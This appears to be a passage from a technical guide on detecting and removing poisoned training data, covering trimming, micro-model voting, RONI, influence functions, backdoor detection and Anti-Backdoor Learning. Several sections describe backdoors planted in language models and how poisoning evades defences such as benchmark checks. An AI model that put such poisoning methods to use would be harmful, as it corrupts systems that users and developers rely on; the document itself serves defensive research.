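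TRIM did much better in practice than the guarantee. Jagielski and colleagues tested it on predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices. For each task, they split 1,400 records evenly into training, validation and test sets, then added enough poisoned records to make up 4% to 20% of the training data.

Without a defence, poisoning at the 20% level changed patients' predicted warfarin doses by a median of 139% with one common kind of regression. On house prices, poisoning multiplied the mean squared error of another kind by 60. With TRIM, the error stayed within 1% of the unpoisoned model's or below it. In one case on house prices, it was 6.4% lower, presumably because TRIM also removed some unhelpful clean records.

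Older defences did badly on the same data. Huber regression, which gives large errors less weight, made the error 3.3 times as large as with no defence. RANSAC, which fits models to random samples and looks for one with few outliers, reduced the damage but left the error at 4.7 times that of the original model. Jagielski and colleagues say these methods failed because they look for records that stand out, and the poisoned records resembled clean ones.

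A real defender may face harder attacks than the ones tested here. The attacker had to keep every input within the range of the clean data, which ruled out a value as extreme as the 20 in the six-point example. The attacks were also designed for ordinary regression, and an attacker who expects trimming may choose records that it won't remove.

### How many records to leave out

The defender also has to give TRIM the number of poisoned records, which they rarely know. Suppose there are two poisoned records at (20,0), but the defender sets TRIM to leave out only one. The best trimmed fit then leaves out (5,5) and keeps both poisoned records, so extra starts don't help. If the defender sets TRIM to leave out two, the best fit is the true line.

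*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) measured this on three real datasets, including the warfarin data. With 4% of the records poisoned, the study gave TRIM estimates of the poisoning rate from 0% to 10%. When the estimate was too low, TRIM left poison in the training data and the test error rose. When it was too high, TRIM removed clean records, which could also raise the error by taking out information the model needed.

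The town could easily make the second mistake. If nobody has tampered with a year of hourly records and the utility sets TRIM to assume that 10% are poisoned, TRIM will remove the 876 hours that the model predicts worst. Those will include hours from heatwaves, cold snaps and holidays.

One solution is to trim generously and then put most of the clean records back. Hubert and colleagues describe a procedure that uses the trimmed fit only to get a reliable model and estimate of the usual error. The analyst then divides every record's residual by that error, drops the records where the result exceeds 2.24 in either direction, and refits the model to the rest. The number of records dropped therefore depends on their errors rather than on a guess made beforehand. If the errors follow a bell curve, this drops about 2.5% of clean records, or 219 hours in a clean year.

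*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) also reports that a wrong estimate can harm both poisoned and clean models. It proposes a defence called BayesClean that needs no estimate. BayesClean uses Bayesian regression, which attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, and rejects records based on that uncertainty.

### Letting slices of the history vote

Trimming treats the history as one pool of records, but the dates can also help if an attack was short. In *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008) divided network traffic into slices of a few hours and trained a separate detector, called a micro-model, on each. An attack confined to a few slices can mislead only the micro-models trained on them, and the others will still classify it as abnormal.

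Each micro-model then labels every record as normal (0) or abnormal (1). The record's score is the weighted share of models that call it abnormal:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_i w_i L_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $L_i$ is the label from model $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, either equal for all models or proportional to the number of records it learned from. Records with a score above a voting threshold $V$ go into a separate set of suspect data. The rest become the training data for one final detector.

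Here the models vote on the training records, and the defender still ends up with a single model. In Wang and Feizi's work on headlines, monthly models vote on each prediction instead.

The vote works only if enough of the micro-models are sound. If an attack has poisoned a share $N_p$ of them, those models label the attack normal and the remaining $1-N_p$ label it abnormal. With equal weights, the vote removes the attack if $1-N_p>V$, where $V$ is the voting threshold. At a threshold of 0.45, this requires that fewer than 55% of the models be poisoned. A lower threshold works with more poisoned models but removes more of the rare clean records.

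Cretu and colleagues tested the method on 500 hours of real traffic, about four million packets of data, from three servers. They used the first 300 hours to train 100 micro-models and the next 100 to train the final detector after the vote. The last 100 hours were for testing. They tried the procedure with two existing detectors, Anagram and Payl:

| Detector and server | Attacks found, no cleaning | Attacks found, after voting | False alarms, no cleaning | False alarms, after voting |
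|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% | 76.8% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
| Payl, lists | 64.2% | 86.5% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

Anagram detected none of the attacks at first because it had learned them as normal from the training traffic. Lowering its alarm threshold would only have produced more false alarms. After the vote removed those attacks from the training data, Anagram detected every one in the test traffic.

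Most alarms were still false because attacks were so rare. On www1, only 99 of about 775,000 test packets belonged to attacks, and about one in nine Anagram alarms was correct.

The results also look somewhat better than they would in practice, because Cretu and colleagues chose the voting threshold that gave the best detection, which a defender without labelled attacks couldn't do. *Towards Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection Sensors* (Ciocarlie, 2010) builds on the same approach but sets the slice length and threshold automatically. On traffic from two sources, these settings performed about as well as the best hand-picked ones.

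### Attacks that outlast the slices

The vote fails when an attack is present in most of the history. To test this, Cretu and colleagues put one attack into every slice and into the data for the final detector. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%, depending on the server.

Their solution was to have the server at each site send the others a model of the traffic that its own vote rejected. Each site then removes any traffic it had accepted that matches what another site rejected. They tested this by poisoning one server at a time with each of four attacks and leaving the other two clean. The poisoned servers detected between 45% and 52% of attacks on average before the exchange, and all of them afterwards.

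The quick way to make this comparison took less than half a minute but roughly doubled the false-alarm rate, because traffic that is abnormal at one site can be legitimate at another. Rechecking the training packets one by one took 11 to 33 minutes and avoided the increase. Both methods work only if at least one other site has caught the attack. A dishonest participant could also use either method to get legitimate data removed.

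Drift is probably a bigger obstacle for electricity records than it was for a few weeks of web traffic. If a new factory opened at the start of the fifth year, the four models trained on earlier years will flag many of the fifth year's clean records as abnormal, and a vote among the town's five yearly models will remove them. The utility could compare only neighbouring years or correct for known growth first, but a long attack can more easily poison every year in a shorter comparison.

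### Detectors trained on contaminated data

No cleaning method removes everything, so it matters how well a detector works when some poison remains in its training data. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) compared 11 detectors on records from a water treatment testbed. They trained each detector on supposedly normal records, which they contaminated by adding records of attacks or by adding noise to some of the normal records, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the clean training data. They set every alarm threshold on a separate set of correctly labelled records.

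The table shows eight of the detectors, each with its F1 score after clean training and its largest drop under any contamination.

| Detector | How it judges a new record | F1, clean training | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | How well a neural network can rebuild a run of 30 records | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | How sparse its surroundings are compared with its neighbours' | 0.876 | 0.660 |
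| Angle-based detection | How much the angles to nearby records vary | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Which side of a boundary around normal data it falls on | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | How well the main patterns of variation can rebuild it | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | How quickly random splits separate it from other records | 0.733 | 0.000 |
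| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from the centre of a trimmed set of records | 0.726 | 0.126 |

The four detectors at the top of the table did best on clean data, but their scores fell the most when the training data contained attacks. Attack records equal to 1% of the training data cut the nearest-neighbour score from 0.848 to about 0.335. A detector that looks for similar records in its training data will accept an attack if it finds a few records of that attack there. PCA summarises the whole training set, so a small share of bad records has less effect on it.

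The drop for the neighbour-based detectors may be larger than a utility should expect. Ozbek and colleagues split the records at random for every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, so records from the same attack could end up in both the contaminated training data and the test data. A test record could then have had a near-copy among the training records assumed to be normal.

PCA's good result also needs caution, because the contamination here was not designed to damage any particular detector. Rubinstein and colleagues had shown that an attacker who targets PCA can make it much easier to evade. Adding noise to normal records did little harm, but the researchers tested only one modest level.

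The last row shows the counterpart of least trimmed squares for data with no separate answer to predict. It had the lowest score on clean data, and its score fell more than PCA's under contamination, so trimming alone did not ensure good detection. Ozbek and colleagues ran it with default settings but tuned some of the other detectors, which may account for part of the difference.

In this study, the researchers could use correctly labelled data to choose each threshold. A utility that doubts its entire history has no such data, and using contaminated records to choose a threshold would probably make the results worse.

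### Rules written in advance

Trimming and voting both estimate what is normal from the suspect records. In *Statistically Testing Training Data for Unwanted Error Patterns using Rule-Oriented Regression*, Rass and Dallinger (2025) propose writing down the patterns to look for before seeing the data. They compare this to a scientific experiment, where researchers should state a hypothesis before collecting evidence. Someone who writes the rules after looking at poisoned data may mistake the poison for a genuine pattern.

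The analyst writes rules such as "if the evening is very cold, demand is high" and defines what "very cold" and "high" mean. Software turns each rule into a function $f_j$ of the inputs, using degrees of membership instead of sharp cut-offs, so that an evening can be partly "very cold". An ordinary regression then combines the rules to predict the recorded answers:

$$y=\beta_0+\beta_1 f_1(x)+\beta_2 f_2(x)+\dots+\varepsilon$$

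where $\varepsilon$ is the error. A statistical test shows whether each rule helps to explain the data. An unwanted rule that turns out to be significant is a warning, and so is an expected rule whose coefficient $\beta_j$ has the wrong sign. Two significant rules that contradict each other may indicate inconsistent labelling.

To find the records behind a suspicious rule, Rass and Dallinger calculate how much of the prediction for record $i$ comes from rule $j$:

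$$\rho_{i,j}=\frac{|\beta_j f_j(x_i)|}{\sum_k |\beta_k f_k(x_i)|}$$

Their software lists the ten records with the highest values for someone to inspect. They describe the ratio as a heuristic with no statistical foundation.

In an artificial set of salary records, the method found the rule "if gender is female, then salary is low". The researchers had built this rule into the data indirectly by giving women less experience. The software generated the rule automatically by combining variables and values. The regression settings determined whether it appeared directly or only through several more specific rules.

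Testing many rules also produces many findings. The default settings gave 433 significant rules on a dataset of Boston house prices. At the usual 5% level, about 50 of every 1,000 meaningless rules will look significant by chance, so the analyst needs a stricter level when the software generates rules in bulk. Some of the Boston findings also contradicted one another. One significant rule linked medium air pollution to low prices, and another linked it to very high prices. This could reflect real differences between neighbourhoods rather than errors in the data.

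None of these datasets contained records planted by an attacker, so the study shows that the method can find patterns, but not how well it finds poisoning. It might help with the six points, where someone who had written down beforehand that $y$ rises with $x$ would notice that the fitted slope is negative, even though the residuals point to the wrong records. With so few points, the negative slope is not statistically significant, but it is a reason to try a trimmed fit. In the town, a rule that demand is higher on very cold evenings than on mild ones would expose poisoning that reversed this relationship, but would miss an attacker who took 10 megawatts off the coldest evenings and still left them well above the mild ones.

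## Measuring what suspect data does to a model's predictions

In the six-point example, the residuals point to (5,5), which is a clean record. The defender can find the poisoned record by measuring how training on each record changes the model's predictions for past cases with known answers, rather than how badly the model predicts the record itself.

Suppose the defender is certain that one more point, (6,6), is correct and keeps it out of training. The line fitted to all six records predicts 2.48 there, which is 3.52 too low. Refitting without (5,5) increases the error to 4.00, while refitting without (20,0) reduces it to zero.

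### Reject on Negative Impact

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), proposed this kind of test for spam filters and called it Reject on Negative Impact, or RONI. It takes each suspect message in turn:

1. Draw 20 messages from the existing pool of mail for training and 50 for testing.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the suspect message.
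3. Count how many more of the 50 test messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with new draws until there are five results, and average them.
5. Reject the suspect message if the average harm is too large.

Tiny training sets help because adding one message to 20 can visibly change the filter, while the effect of adding one to 10,000 would usually be too small to measure.

Nelson and colleagues tried RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and 105 messages from dictionary attacks, which make a filter distrust legitimate mail in general. About 25 of the 50 test messages were legitimate. Each attack message caused the filter to classify at least 6.8 fewer legitimate messages correctly on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced that number by more than 4.4. A threshold between those two values caught every attack message without flagging any ordinary spam.

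The gap is wide, but the test was small and is described as preliminary. It produced no false alarms among 120 clean messages, yet the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.5%, and at that rate a large organisation would lose a lot of mail.

RONI failed against the focused attack, which makes a spam filter block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid. It couldn't distinguish the attack messages from ordinary spam. The target email hasn't arrived yet, so the test messages may contain nothing like it, and training on the attack messages barely changes the filter's errors on the test messages.

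A later version, tRONI, checks the effect on the attacker's targets. This assumes that the defender knows the targets, as *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) tested both versions on targeted poisoning of Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps. tRONI caught more of the poisoned records, but both versions missed most of those that did little harm individually. The study also warns that a small training sample can understate the harm a record does in the full training set.

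RONI did even worse on regression. When Jagielski and colleagues compared it with TRIM, RONI left the model's error 18% higher than with no defence, presumably because it removed useful clean records and kept poisoned ones. On the house price data, it took about 16 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for TRIM.

The computation required grows quickly with the size of the model. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of removing each of 50 records from the training data of GPT2-small, an early and very small language model. Random choices in training, such as the order of the records, can change a model more than one record does, so the study repeated the whole comparison 50 times and averaged the results.

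### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions estimate what would happen if the defender removed a record and retrained, using only the model they already have. In the form that Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, use, the influence of a training record $z$ on a trusted case $z'$ is

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z')=\nabla_\theta L(z',\theta^*)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*)$$

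where $L$ is the loss and $\theta^*$ is the trained model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor is the gradient of the record's loss, which describes how the record pulls on each parameter. The Hessian, $H$, describes how strongly the training set as a whole resists a change in the parameters, so its inverse converts the pull into a movement. The first factor converts that movement into a change in the loss on the trusted case.

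Dividing the result by the number of training records gives the estimated change in loss if the record were left out. A negative value means the model would do better without the record. Some papers use the opposite sign because they describe giving the record more weight instead of removing it.

Take the town's 50 evenings again, with 45 readings of exactly 100 megawatts and five that someone raised to 130. The model predicts the average, 103, so its squared loss on a trusted evening of 100 is 9. For one of the raised readings, the formula gives

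$$6\times\tfrac{1}{2}\times(-54)=-162$$

and dividing by 50 gives −3.24. Refitting without that reading actually lowers the loss by 3.00, so the estimate is close.

The estimate is much less accurate for the group. The five individual estimates add up to a predicted fall in loss of 16.2, but the loss can't fall by more than 9. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that the standard method cannot capture interactions within a group because it adds up the effects of single records.

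The estimate can also be badly wrong for a single record with high leverage. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows that influence functions omit the leverage correction in linear regression. In the six-point example, that correction exposed the poisoned point. The table shows how much the prediction at $x=6$ changes when each of the six points is left out.

| Record left out | Actual change | Influence-function estimate |
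|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| (2,2) | +0.21 | +0.16 |
| (3,3) | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| (4,4) | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| (5,5) | −0.48 | −0.40 |
| (20,0) | +3.52 | +0.12 |

The true value at $x=6$ is 6 and the model predicts 2.48, so a large positive change is an improvement. The estimates are reasonable for the five clean points but about 30 times too small for the poisoned one, so a defender who relied on them would remove (1,1) first.

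### Influence functions in large models

The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss. Neural networks rarely get there, and the Hessian of a large model is too big to invert, so researchers approximate the inverse. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the method performed poorly in most settings. They blame both problems, and also the more basic fact that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

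Sindlinger and colleagues tested the method against retrained models in November 2026. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words), once with all the text and once without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They selected the test questions that only the model trained on all the text got right, because it probably learned to answer them from the removed sentences. A good influence function should rank those sentences highest.

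The results varied widely by subject. With the best of three approximations, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the right pattern for phrases such as "there are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, the share was at most 35%. A keyword search scored 100% on the reflexive pronouns but did worse than the best influence function on most other subjects.

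Many of the other highly ranked sentences were indirectly relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for a question about "the boy hurt himself". These sentences are useful for studying how models learn grammar, but relevant sentences that are clean are false alarms when searching for poisoned records.

Researchers have found more planted errors by changing which aspect of a model's predictions they measure. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave wrong labels to 20% of 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, then ranked all 45,000 by their estimated harm to predictions on 5,000 trusted photographs. With an influence function based on the loss, 65% of the top-ranked tenth had wrong labels. The share rose to 78% when they instead measured how far the correct label's score exceeded the highest score among the other labels. Removing that tenth and retraining raised accuracy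 by about two percentage points.

The researchers also used science questions to plant a backdoor in Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. Three of the four methods they tried did no better than chance when they measured the loss on the model's whole response. The fourth, TracIn, is related to influence functions and adds up a record's effect over several stages of training. When it scored only the answer, not the explanation around it, about 95% of the records in the top 5% of its ranking were poisoned. After the researchers removed the top 10% and retrained the model, the backdoor's success rate fell from 81% to about 5%.

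The retraining result is strong evidence that the ranking found the cause. But the researchers already knew what the backdoor did, whereas a defender who has never seen the trigger has no bad answer to trace back to the training data.

Other results also suggest using these scores to decide what to inspect first. *f-INE* (2025) describes a method that allows for randomness in training. The top fifth of its ranking contained more than 60% of the poisoned instructions about one politician, compared with 44% for an earlier method and the 20% expected from a random ranking. An analyst who read only that fifth would save a lot of reading but miss over a third of the poisoned instructions. For models that summarise text, *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses influence on 1,000 clean documents only to draw up a shortlist, then applies a separate filter based on meaning.

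### Comparing the old model with the new one

A utility that retrains every month mainly needs to know whether the new model is safe to use, and may not need a score for every record. It can check the new model by running it and the old one on the same past cases. Bursztein calls this backtesting, and also suggests trying the new classifier on a fraction of live traffic. Live traffic can include kinds of message that the past cases lack, but somebody then has to work out which version was right.

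The comparison should cover individual cases as well as averages. Two spam filters that each misclassify 200 of 10,000 messages have the same accuracy but could disagree on as many as 400. In the earlier example of targeted poisoning, forecasts for the 20 coldest hours were 10 megawatts too low, which barely changed the typical error over the year. If the utility subtracts the old version's predictions from the new version's, those 20 hours stand out by about 10 megawatts, because both versions' errors are measured against the same reading and its noise cancels out. The utility can then use the known answers to tell which version is wrong.

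The utility can sort the cases by the size of the difference and see what the cases with the largest differences have in common, such as a temperature range or a time of day. Retraining on clean data also changes predictions, so the utility needs a baseline, which it can take from the differences after earlier retrainings it trusts.

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) applies a version of this check to language models. It looks for poisoning that makes a model insert certain content whenever it does a particular task, such as writing verse. The method doesn't require correct answers, but it needs the base model from before the suspect training.

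The method first runs the base model and the new model on up to 30 prompts for each of 141 tasks, compares the probabilities they give to each possible next word, and shortlists the three tasks where these probabilities differ most. It then looks for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the new model's responses to a task and in none of the base model's.

Sun and colleagues trained 108 models on 1,000 clean examples plus 10 to 50 poisoned ones. The poisoning worked at least 60% of the time in 53 of them, and the method identified the right task for 45 of those. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

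Both stages were necessary. The poisoned task had the largest difference in only 12 of the 108 models, because harmless training had changed other tasks more. When the researchers skipped the shortlist and searched all 141 tasks for repeated phrases, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because even harmless training can make a model use a phrase like "make sure" in most of its summaries.

### DIVA

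If a defender has neither trusted cases nor a trusted old model, they may still be able to estimate how well a model ought to do. Chang, Dost and colleagues (2023), in *Poison is Not Traceless*, propose a system called DIVA for this situation. It judges a whole dataset at once:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect dataset and measure its accuracy on that same dataset.
2. Calculate about two dozen measures of how hard the dataset is to classify, such as how much its classes overlap.
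3. Use these measures to estimate the accuracy that the classifier would have on clean cases.
4. Flag the dataset if the observed accuracy is higher than the estimate by more than a threshold.

The estimate comes from a regression that Chang and colleagues fitted to other datasets, some of which they had poisoned. If the observed accuracy is 90% and the user tolerates a relative difference of 5%, the threshold is 4.5 percentage points.

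High observed accuracy can be a bad sign because an attacker may choose false labels that a classifier can learn consistently. The classifier's predictions then match the poisoned labels but are wrong on clean cases. Random labelling mistakes lower accuracy on suspect and clean data at a similar rate, so they should leave a smaller gap between the two.

The weak part is the estimate, which was typically off by 10 to 12 points on ten real datasets, more than twice the threshold in that example. Chang and colleagues report that DIVA would score a poisoned dataset higher than a clean one 76% and 78% of the time for two attacks, and 60% of the time for a third, which often failed to harm the classifier. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

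On artificial data, DIVA used a threshold set to pass 98% of clean datasets without labelling mistakes. It caught 12% of the datasets in which an attacker had changed 5% of the labels, and 66% of those with 40% changed. At the same threshold, it also flagged half of the clean datasets that had been given random mistakes in 40% of their labels.

DIVA is meant for poisoning in general but was tested only on false labels in two-class tasks. It checks for damage to overall accuracy, so it would probably miss backdoors like those in Khan and Abusaqer's experiment.

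### Harm that the trusted cases don't cover

A test on past cases misses any poison that doesn't affect those cases. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) raises this objection to methods that look for corrupt data through its effect on a test set. RONI's failure against the focused attack is an example, and Sun and colleagues measured a similar effect. When they removed the poisoned task from their list of 141, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean and identified the wrong task for the other eight.

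A larger trusted set helps up to a point. If poisoning affects one input in 1,000, a random set of 50 cases has about a 5% chance of including an affected one, and a set of 2,000 has about an 86% chance. But one extra mistake in 2,000 raises the error rate by only 0.05 percentage points, too little to notice in an average.

Choosing the cases deliberately works better. The town has few very cold evenings, so the utility should put as many verified ones as it can spare into the trusted set and report the model's errors on them separately. A spam filter's operators could do the same for messages they must not lose, such as bids and invoices. This doesn't work for a backdoor, because the defender can't write a test case for a trigger they haven't thought of.

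### Records that do harm only together

A test of harm can also fail to catch two poisoned records at (20,0), which mask each other's residuals. The fitted line misses the trusted point (6,6) by 3.58. Removing one poisoned record reduces this error only to 3.52, while removing the clean record (1,1) reduces it to 3.08. A defender who tests records one at a time and rejects the most harmful one would remove a clean record and keep both poisoned ones, although removing both poisoned records would reduce the error to zero.

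*Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) notes that records can mask or reinforce one another's effects. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which used influence functions to study how a small language model learns grammar, warns that these functions may not capture redundancy, where only removing a whole group of records has a measurable effect.

Testing every group is impossible for all but the smallest datasets. A year of hourly readings contains about 38 million pairs, and far more groups of three. *Finding Most Influential Sets* gives an efficient way to find the most influential group of a chosen size, but only for certain simple regression problems. For other models, the defender needs some reason to test particular records together, such as the shared device or account used in Baracaldo and colleagues' method.

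The clean data a defender uses in the test also matters. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data with little effect on its own can change a model's behaviour once clean data is added, so testing the poisoned data in isolation can miss the harm.

### Honest records that look harmful

A record can worsen a model's predictions on past cases because those cases are out of date. Suppose the town has 50 evening readings of 100 megawatts each, and the first genuine reading from the lockdown is 85. Adding it lowers the model's prediction from 100 to 99.7. The squared loss on a trusted evening from before the lockdown rises from 0 to 0.09, so the new reading looks slightly harmful, but the loss on a verified evening during the lockdown falls from 225 to about 216.

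If the utility used only the older cases, it would find that every accurate reading from the spring made its forecasts worse. This can also happen without drift if the trusted set contains poison, as in Baracaldo and colleagues' simulation.

The utility should therefore keep older and recent trusted cases in separate sets. A record that worsens predictions on both sets is a reasonable candidate for quarantine, but one that worsens them only on the older set may just reflect a change in the town. The recent cases need independent checks, for example against the power stations' output, because someone who can alter both the new training records and the new test cases can make poisoned records appear to improve predictions.

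## Poisoned data that the model predicts well

A record with a small prediction error may still be poisoned. Training reduces the error on poisoned records as well as genuine ones, so a model that has learned an attacker's pattern will predict the attacker's records accurately.

Suppose someone plants a backdoor in a year of the town's records. The trigger is an odd sequence of temperature readings just before 88 of the 8,760 hours, and for each of those hours the attacker has changed the recorded demand from about 100 megawatts to exactly 70. A model that ignores the trigger has a squared loss of about 900 on each altered hour, or about 79,000 in total. Its loss on the other 8,672 hours averages 4, or about 35,000 in total. Learning to predict 70 after the trigger can therefore remove more than two thirds of the total loss.

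Once the model has learned this rule, its loss on the altered hours is close to zero. Its loss on the genuine hours still averages 4, because they contain noise that no rule can predict. If the utility drops the worst-predicted tenth of the year, it removes 876 genuine hours and keeps all 88 altered ones.

A simpler model may detect the poisoning better. The vanilla load forecasting model has no input for the sequence of recent temperatures, so it can't learn the trigger, and the altered hours would keep residuals of about −30. This is another reason to keep a simpler model for checking the data, although it won't help if it can also represent the trigger or if the changes are small compared with ordinary noise.

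### Why ordinary accuracy survives

Khan and Abusaqer's backdoored classifiers kept nearly all their accuracy on clean images. The planted rule applies only when the trigger appears, and a flexible model can learn it with almost no change to its other predictions.

In 2025 the European Space Agency ran a competition on this problem, which Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*. The organisers made 45 models for forecasting spacecraft telemetry, each with a different hidden trigger, by further training a clean model on partly poisoned data. Kotowski and colleagues warn that performance figures are unlikely to reveal the poisoning, because the poisoned models behave almost identically to the clean one when no trigger is present. More than 200 teams tried to reconstruct the triggers. The organisers gave them the clean model and the length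 of each trigger, which a real defender might not have.

Training on a poisoned dataset can improve a model's test scores. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, trained two small language models on datasets in which 2% to 10% of the examples were poisoned. On unaltered benchmarks for three tasks, the models scored 2 to 37 points higher than the comparison models. The backdoors worked on at least 91% of inputs that contained the trigger. The gains presumably came from the clean examples, which made up most of the data. A developer who accepts any dataset that raises the score on a trusted test would have accepted these datasets.

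### Anti-Backdoor Learning

The idea that low loss can be a warning sign comes from image classification. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine attacks in turn and tracked the loss on clean and poisoned images separately. With every attack, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean images during the first few epochs, or passes through the training data. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

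A model has to handle different breeds, poses and backgrounds to classify clean photographs of cats, but it can classify the poisoned images by the trigger alone, since the trigger reliably appears with one label. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker can't easily make the trigger harder to learn, because the backdoor would then be weak or require many more poisoned records. In their tests, the loss on poisoned images fell fastest for the strongest attacks.

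They found that deleting the images with the lowest loss after a few epochs doesn't work as a defence. The loss on poisoned images falls rapidly on average, but some of them keep a high loss and would not be deleted. Several attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, so the remaining ones can be enough for an attack to work. Waiting longer doesn't help, because after about 20 epochs many clean images also have a low loss.

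Their method, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), first widens the gap. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, it replaces the ordinary loss $\ell$ on each image with

$$\text{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot\ell$$

where $\gamma$ is a threshold, set to 0.5. While an image's loss is above 0.5, training reduces it as usual. Below 0.5 the sign flips, and training pushes the loss back up. A loss of 0.5 means that the model gives the correct label a probability of about 61%. Clean images tend to stay near that level, but the loss on poisoned images falls so fast that many of them drop well below it.

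ABL then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss. For the remaining 80 epochs, it trains the model to do well on the other 99% and badly on the isolated images:

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{average loss on the 99\%}-\text{average loss on the isolated 1\%}$$

The second term breaks the link between the trigger and the label. A small sample is enough because the other poisoned images depend on the same link.

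Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL reduced the average success rate from 97.7% to 7.7% and raised accuracy on clean images from 83.6% to 84.8%. The best of three earlier defences left the success rate at 20.4% and lowered accuracy to 80.4%. ABL isolates 1% of the images whether or not any are poisoned, so it reduces the effect of poisoning more than it detects it. On entirely clean data, it lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points.

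Results varied by attack, and the most resistant one still succeeded 29.8% of the time. ABL was also less effective when the trigger was blended into the whole image. Li and colleagues suspect this is because clean images can contain similar patterns. Four attacks succeeded between 5% and 27% of the time when half of the training images were poisoned, and between 5% and 69% of the time when 70% were.

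A defender who wants a list of quarantined records could instead discard the suspicious images and retrain. In a test against one simple attack, discarding the 20% of images that ABL ranked as most suspicious and retraining from scratch reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 11.2%, while unlearning reduced it to 3.0%. Only 10% of the images were poisoned, so at least half of the discarded images were clean.

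### Why low loss is less useful in forecasting

In *TIMEGUARD*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted thirteen defences, most of them designed for classifiers, to forecasting models. They worked with time series with several channels, meaning quantities recorded side by side, such as the traffic at each of several hundred road sensors. In the main experiments, the attacker altered 30% of the channels.

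They scored each defence that acts on the training data or the model with

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[1+\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{P_0}{P}\right)-\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{C_0}{C}\right)\right]$$

Here $P$ is the distance between the forecast on triggered inputs and the forecast the attacker wants, so a large $P$ is good. $C$ is the ordinary forecast error on clean inputs. $P_0$ and $C_0$ are the same quantities for the undefended model. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that scores near 1 defeats the backdoor with little loss of accuracy.

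ABL and another method, both of which rely only on training loss, averaged 0.497 against two attacks on road traffic data, so they were ineffective overall. Each training example was a window of 12 past readings and the 12 readings to predict. The losses on poisoned and clean windows became similar within a few epochs.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons why poisoned and clean windows are hard to tell apart by their loss. A forecaster predicts continuous values instead of choosing a label, which encourages it to reach a low loss on both. The windows also overlap, so a single altered reading appears in 24 of them. Some windows contain only part of the planted pattern and are hard to predict, which makes the difference in loss even less clear.

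Other defences failed because they judged whole windows. If someone alters three of the town's ten substations, the seven untouched ones dominate any average over the window. Methods that filter whole windows scored at most about 0.54. Several defences that start from verified clean data did better, and the best, PDB, averaged 0.666 against the same two attacks.

The remedy, TimeGuard, decides separately for each channel which windows to trust. It begins with two tests that need no clean data:

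1. Train a second model to run time backwards and reconstruct the history from the readings that followed. A backdoor links a trigger to a false future but needs no link in the other direction, so poisoned windows should be harder to reconstruct. Keep the 20% with the lowest backward error.
2. Measure how closely each window resembles its nearest neighbours in the same channel. Planted windows tend to be near-copies of one another, so keep the 20% that are least like their neighbours.

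Only windows that pass both tests enter the initial training set. After ten epochs, TimeGuard gradually adds more until it uses half of the windows. It first selects windows that don't closely resemble others, then takes the ones with the lowest loss from these. Poisoned windows with a low loss should resemble others too closely to be selected.

On the traffic data, TimeGuard averaged 0.841 against three attacks and increased the error on clean inputs by at most 2.5%. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the resemblance test from the later stage and selected by loss alone, the average against two of the attacks fell from 0.838 to 0.597. The average fell to 0.493 when the method evaluated whole windows instead of separate channels. Removing the backward model lowered the score by only about 0.01.

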